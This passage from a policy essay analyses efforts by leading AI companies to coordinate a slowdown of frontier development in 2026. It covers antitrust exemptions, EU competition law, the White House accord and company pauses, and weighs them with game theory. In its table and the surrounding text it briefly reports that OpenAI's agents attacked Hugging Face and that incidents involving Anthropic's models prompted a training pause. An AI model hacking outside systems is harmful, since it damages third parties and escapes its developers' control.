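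The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American law protects such lobbying even when competitors do it together. Agreeing to ask for a mandatory slowdown is therefore much less risky for the companies than agreeing to slow down.

### The request for an exemption

In the September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The narrow waiver would not necessarily cover an agreement that came out of those conversations.

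The administration uses "moat-digging" to mean building defences against competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He argues that regulation would protect the leading companies from newcomers, and that also asking for an exemption makes the request more suspicious (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump has also rejected calls for regulation. But a safety agreement could need both regulation and an exemption too, so a company's motive can't be inferred from the request.

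In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let AI companies share information about specified dangers, including weapons development, loss of human control and AI that improves itself in ways that create such risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, use or release of AI. Its sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The announcement, Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), includes praise from Google but does not mention joint delays.

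Several conditions in the bill would affect how stable an agreement could be:

- Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they started, naming the specific risk and the scope of the limit. A pause tied to one dangerous capability would fit this better than a general slowdown.
- If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the *exclusive* purpose of reducing the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of their action serving other ends. Saving money on research makes restraint easier to keep, but a company that joined partly for that reason could lose its protection.
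- The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. A government that thought a slowdown would help China could use this power to end one.

The bill does not specify how companies may punish a member that cheats. If they jointly refused to sell that member chips or computing time, it could sue them for a boycott, and they could not be sure that the exemption covered them. Some of the best penalties for breaking a lawful agreement could therefore be illegal.

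The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier version from June, gave companies less secure protection than the Senate bill. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well, and either agency could have removed their protection by deciding they were not acting in good faith, a question the Senate bill leaves to a court. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

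Supporters modelled the proposal on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that warn each other about hacking. But such exemptions can become unreliable. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure was keeping the 2015 law in force only until 11 December, while industry groups asked for an extension through 2035. If a restraint agreement depended on an exemption with a fixed end date, its members would know when they would have to stop cooperating, and the agreement could unravel early, like cooperation in a repeated game with a known last round. Congress could reduce this risk by continuing to protect agreements made before the exemption expired.

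### Exemption, guidance or regulation

Supporters of an exemption argue that fear of lawsuits already stops useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an essay by two lawyers who developed an earlier version of the proposal, cites testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. According to that testimony, antitrust concerns had kept the group's members from discussing how to counter distillation, although all of them would benefit from stopping it. This is better evidence than a company's general complaint about the law, but companies can also use antitrust as an excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption.

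Felstead also supports a narrow exemption for sharing information, and suggests that Congress adapt the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover pauses. That law requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits registered companies' damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a particular danger. Companies could then defend a pause in court, but might still lose.

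Agency guidance would be quicker. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, took that dissent as a sign that the FTC might write new guidelines. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the old ones. Several organisations, including the research institute RAND, asked them to cover AI security, but by August the agencies had issued nothing on it.

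Restoring the old text alone would do little to help a restraint agreement. It contained a promise not to challenge most research collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts could take their place. An agreement that left out three equally capable developers would not threaten competition, but it would do little to slow frontier AI development.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to say. A favourable answer describes only its present intention. Just Security warns that these reviews often take months, which could use up much of a three-to-seven-month lead over outsiders. Guidance also cannot prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. The subscribers could have sued even if the FTC had approved of everything the companies said.

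Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey by the business lobby, oppose an exemption, and many of them would welcome guidance. One notes that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another prefers guidance because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can amend a law. Some think the rule of reason can already handle legitimate cooperation. That may be true of sharing test results, but it is less convincing for an agreement to slow down, because courts might not apply the rule of reason to it at all. One panellist doubts that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition after *Professional Engineers*, and a court could have the same doubt.

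Others want government rules instead of promises between companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and treats structured safety talks as a stopgap until the federal government takes the lead. A member of the Chamber's panel argues that developers have shown they lack the incentive to protect the public, so the government should regulate them in advance. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a middle course in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and developers that opted in would gain protection from some lawsuits over misuse of their models. They would make commitments to a certifier rather than to each other, but a developer that wanted to race could decline to join.

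| Option | Private antitrust suits over a joint slowdown | How members could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Fully possible | Public pressure and the threat to race | Companies avoid clear commitments |
| Agency guidance | Still possible | Contracts, with some risk | Does not bind courts, states or later administrations |
| Exemption | Fail if the companies prove their purpose | Contracts and auditors | Could shelter a profit cartel |
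| Legal limits | Largely impossible | The government enforces them | Needs political support it lacked in 2026 |

Legal limits would make a slowdown most stable, because state penalties would deter violations in place of the threat of a dangerous race, and the limits would also bind domestic companies that would not have signed an agreement. Felstead likewise calls legislation the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. An antitrust exemption is the next best option, but only if the companies can show that safety was their purpose. Antitrust guidance would help most with preparations for an agreement, such as common tests and incident reports.

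### Public benefits in European law

European law gives companies a clearer way to defend an agreement that benefits the public. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit technical development. The Commission applied that ban to the German carmakers. But Article 101(3) permits an agreement if the companies prove that it improves products or promotes progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

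In 2023 the European Commission explained how these conditions apply to agreements on sustainability, which it defines broadly to include human rights and resilient infrastructure. Companies may count benefits to society as a whole, such as cleaner air, if the people who benefit from the agreement largely overlap with the customers it harms. Those customers' share of the benefit must at least make up for the harm.

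In the earlier example, a slowdown spared people outside the firms 180 units of expected harm. Suppose customers lose 40 by waiting for better models. If they make up a tenth of the people protected, their share of the benefit is 18 and the agreement fails the test. If they make up a quarter, their share is 45 and the agreement passes. The test is therefore easier to meet for a technology that most people use. However, the Commission wants benefits to be concrete and verifiable, and experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nobody has yet tested whether AI safety counts as sustainability.

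The 2023 guidelines also offer a simpler route for sustainability standards. Members must be free to exceed the standard, which the carmakers' agreement did not allow. A restraint agreement could meet that condition, because any member could be more cautious than the rest. It would probably fail another, which requires that the members hold no more than 20 percent of the market or that the standard not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The leading developers would then have to rely on Article 101(3). The guidelines allow an agreement under that article to cover a whole industry if the companies still compete strongly on at least one important aspect, such as price. An agreement on pacing that left prices alone could meet this condition.

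A company that judged the conditions wrongly could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, and the agreement would be void. An exemption passed by Congress would not protect it in Europe, so companies that sell their models in both the United States and Europe would need an agreement that satisfied both legal systems.

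## The 2026 pledges to slow down as a test of the theory

Between July and December 2026, people at the leading AI companies went from asking for a way to slow down to announcing some slowdowns of their own. The companies disclosed no agreed limits, but they did make public promises. Comparing those promises with their conduct is a first test of the theory, though over a short period.

### From a staff statement to four chief executives

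On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

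A company's staff gave up very little by signing, and their signatures committed the company to nothing. The AI Daily Brief lists the objections that quickly followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. That objection leaves out the disadvantage of stopping alone, which can keep a company racing even if it would prefer that all the companies slow down together.

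Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. According to Berkowitz's timetable, Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Nobody had yet specified how fast companies could go, when a slowdown would start or how to check that a company had slowed down. Amodei had committed Anthropic to only one of the essay's three steps, embedded evaluators, and left limits on the rate of progress to coordination between companies with government support. The endorsements therefore created no rule that a company could break. They could still have changed what the companies expected of each other, which matters in a stag hunt, where each company is willing to hold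 back if it trusts the others to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that planned to race would have endorsed the essay just as readily, so its endorsement would not be evidence that it meant to slow down.

Late that night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that serve the companies they regulate. Slowing down alone would be evidence of a company's sincerity, but a company that refused might still be sincere, because it could be afraid of losing the race.

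### The White House accord

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Developers monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
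- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding.

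A company can do all of this at any speed, so racing would not breach the accord. The accord is also easy to keep, since the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The article quotes their statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", whereas a restraint agreement would make each company's limits depend on what the others did.

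The outside audit is the term most likely to change behaviour, but its value depends on who does the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in that choice, though her firm sells such assessments. The regular meetings could also become useful, as similar meetings were for the sugar refiners.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman said the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. Postponing a listing slows AI development only if it leaves the company with less money to spend on development. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

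### What the companies did

The table covers the three companies that led the market in the autumn. The dates of some pauses are approximate.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Release, pause or delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| By late July | Anthropic | Suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks | Export controls |
| By late July | OpenAI | Delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 | Officials' concern about its capabilities |
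| After the July break-in | OpenAI | Paused training and locked away a research model | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| After late July | Anthropic | Paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents involving its own models |
| By September | OpenAI | Had GPT-6 Astra | Competition |
| About 30 September to 18 November | Google | Released four models, the last being Gemini 4 Neon | Competition |
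| 9 November | Anthropic | Introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Competition |
| By 18 November | OpenAI | Had GPT-6.2 Astra | Competition |
| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Voluntary |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Paused general release of new frontier models | Voluntary, until its misuse filters improve |

Artificial Analysis counted four Google models in seven weeks and ranked Neon behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI had reported GPT-6 Astra's results on a mathematics benchmark.

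The pauses after incidents are weak evidence of willingness to cooperate, since a company would also stop to repair its security under full competition. The delays the government imposed are even weaker evidence. According to Nolan, Anthropic's summer pause lasted several weeks, so an incident may have interrupted the company's training for about as long as its later voluntary delay will.

The distinction between forced and voluntary restraint is not entirely clear. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay in November, but in September he had urged all developers to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to them. The delay may therefore have been partly a response to another company's accident.

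Forced pauses could also make cooperation easier by showing companies that they can survive a short stop. OpenAI stopped some training after July and still had one of the two best models in November. In the restraint example at δ = 0.8, if a company gets 0 in a period when it holds back alone, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5 percent likely to do the same. If it gets 4 instead, the required probability falls to about 17 percent.

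Google's four releases are weaker evidence of saying one thing and doing another than their timing suggests. The first came at about the time of the accord, but training and testing a model takes months, so Google must have begun work on at least some of these models before Hassabis endorsed pacing. A slowdown that started in September might not show up in releases until 2027. Google DeepMind's account of its progress is stronger evidence. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 November the company credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains, and the use of AI to improve AI is what Amodei most wants to slow.

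### How six weeks became two or three days

When Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on future ones. Its existing models stayed on sale.

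Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. The group models how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, and estimates how much a given measure delays a milestone. Lifland stresses that Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research.

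The run that starts in January will benefit from whatever Anthropic learns in the meantime. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, as in the older estimate for pretraining, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 13 percent more out of every operation. At the 16-fold rate estimated for recent models, it gets about 38 percent more.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept it throughout the period when AI takes over research, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of about four weeks. These estimates depend on a model of events that have not happened yet, so the ranking of the two measures is more reliable than the estimated length of either delay.

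### Was the delay a costly signal?

Rivals learn more from a promise that would be too expensive for a company planning to cheat. Economists call such a promise a "costly signal" and use "cheap talk" for promises that cost nothing to make.

Suppose that in the restraint example a company can persuade its rival to hold back by first delaying its own work. A patient company, with δ = 0.8, would then keep the agreement and get 50 instead of the 30 it gets from racing, so it would give up as much as 20 to win its rival's trust. An impatient company, with δ = 0.5, would cheat as soon as its rival held back and get 22 instead of 12, so it would give up at most 10. Only the patient company would accept a delay that loses it between 10 and 20. Both would accept a smaller loss, so the rival couldn't tell from it which kind of company it faced.

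The lower limit is *D* − *P*, the amount a cheat gains by fooling its rival for one period, which in this example is more than one and a half periods of racing income. If a period is three months, the delay would have to cost the company about five months of racing income. A six-week delay alone would probably cost too little, though the loss of more than 100 capabilities staff and the pause in releases add to the cost.

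The strength of the signal depends on the delay's cost to Anthropic, which may not match its effect on safety. Anthropic could lose a lot of sales if its next model reaches customers six weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only days. So the AI Futures Project's low estimate does not by itself show that the delay costs Anthropic little. But it does mean that a rival worried mainly about Anthropic's lead in AI research has little reason to feel safer.

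Commenters on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, disagreed about how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. If so, it gave up almost nothing. RogerDearnaley pointed to the staff moves as a real sacrifice. Jacob Young thought a fake pause would provoke a whistleblower, so going back on such a public announcement would hurt Anthropic.

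Investors did not seem to think the delay would hurt Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But Anthropic had been listed for only eleven days, and a single day's price change is not enough to isolate the effect of the delay from other influences. Investors may also have liked the delay because they expected other firms to follow or thought it would prevent an expensive accident.

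### Four explanations of the companies' motives

The episode fits cheap talk quite well up to the end of November. The companies endorsed a slowdown without defining it, signed an accord made up partly of things they already did, and kept releasing models. Anthropic's record also gives a reason for doubt. The Next Web reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic weakened its own safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for a coordinated slowdown and then released the model anyway. Cheap talk explains the measures of 30 November less well, unless it turns out that the companies gave up little by taking them.

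Those measures look more like an attempt by one firm to lead, hoping others will follow. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives an example from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors in November are consistent with this, as they came two months after Anthropic promised embedded evaluators. However, Altman had made a similar promise in September, and the accord also called for outside evaluation.

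Rivals give up less by copying a practice that wins recruits than by copying a slowdown, and in Gan's model they are less likely to match a slowdown when there are several of them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related objection that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay in the lead, and so draws others into that race as well as into better safety practices.

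Leadership would still explain the short delay. RogerDearnaley's example supposes that things go well about 80 percent of the time if Anthropic moves quickly and 60 percent if a rival does. Under those assumptions, Anthropic would let a more dangerous developer win the race if it stopped altogether, but might not if it gave up only a few weeks of its lead.

A tacit understanding is harder to find in the record. If each company were slowing down only as long as the others did, Google's run of releases should have made Anthropic speed up. Instead, Anthropic announced a delay twelve days after the last of them. The subscribers who sued in September allege an actual agreement, but the firms' public conduct since then looks independent. An understanding about internal research, which outsiders cannot see, remains possible, but METR found that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its earlier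 pace in October, which gives no sign of joint restraint in the first weeks.

Sacks explained the pledges as a bid for favourable regulation, and the timing gives this some support. The second essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut and shortly before the balance of power in Washington was due to shift (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for. The companies had also asked for an antitrust exemption.

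The contents of Amodei's proposal fit this explanation less well. A company looking for protection would want a federal law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and argues that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. He would also let the government block training runs, including Anthropic's. Mandatory tests and evaluators could still burden a small competitor more than a company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market, so his proposal is not clearly against Anthropic's interests.

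Cheap talk seems to be the best explanation of the accord, and leadership seems to be the best explanation of Anthropic's delay. The companies need not share a motive, and one company can have several. A developer that is behind may endorse pacing because it hopes the leader will slow down, while the leader may sincerely fear an accident and also prefer rules it can accept.

### What would tell these explanations apart

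| Explanation | Conduct that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Anthropic used the delay for other capabilities work, or drops its limits as soon as a rival pulls ahead |
| Leadership | Anthropic keeps some limits for a time at a visible cost, and rivals adopt similar ones without an incident |
| Tacit understanding | Several companies slow down together, and speed up together after one breaks ranks |
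| Bid for regulation | Companies lose interest in restraint once Congress acts or refuses to, and oppose strict bills that give them no protection |

January will be an early test, because Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. An extension while rivals released stronger models would be much better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks. Internal schedules from before November would also help, because they would show whether the run had been ready to start. METR's embedded team might be able to see them. The same team could tell rivals whether the chips meant for pretraining had sat idle, served customers or been used for more reinforcement learning.

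The strength of this evidence would depend on how often a company that was not holding back would look the same. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that Anthropic is willing to make a real sacrifice to slow down, and that a willing company would announce such a delay 60 percent of the time. An unwilling company would still announce one 30 percent of the time, because schedules slip and the publicity is good. The announcement would then raise the estimate to only 67 percent. If evaluators also confirmed that the run had been ready and the chips had not gone to other capabilities work, and this were five times as likely for a willing company as for an unwilling one, the estimate would rise to 91 percent.

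Even detailed evidence about the autumn cannot fully establish what the companies would have done without the pledges. Google might have released five models instead of four, and OpenAI might have trained more after repairing its security. Porter could estimate the effect of the railroad cartel because he had years of weekly figures that covered both cooperation and price wars. By early December, there were less than three months of data on the pledges, no agreed limit to measure them against, and no period in which all the leading companies were known to be holding back.
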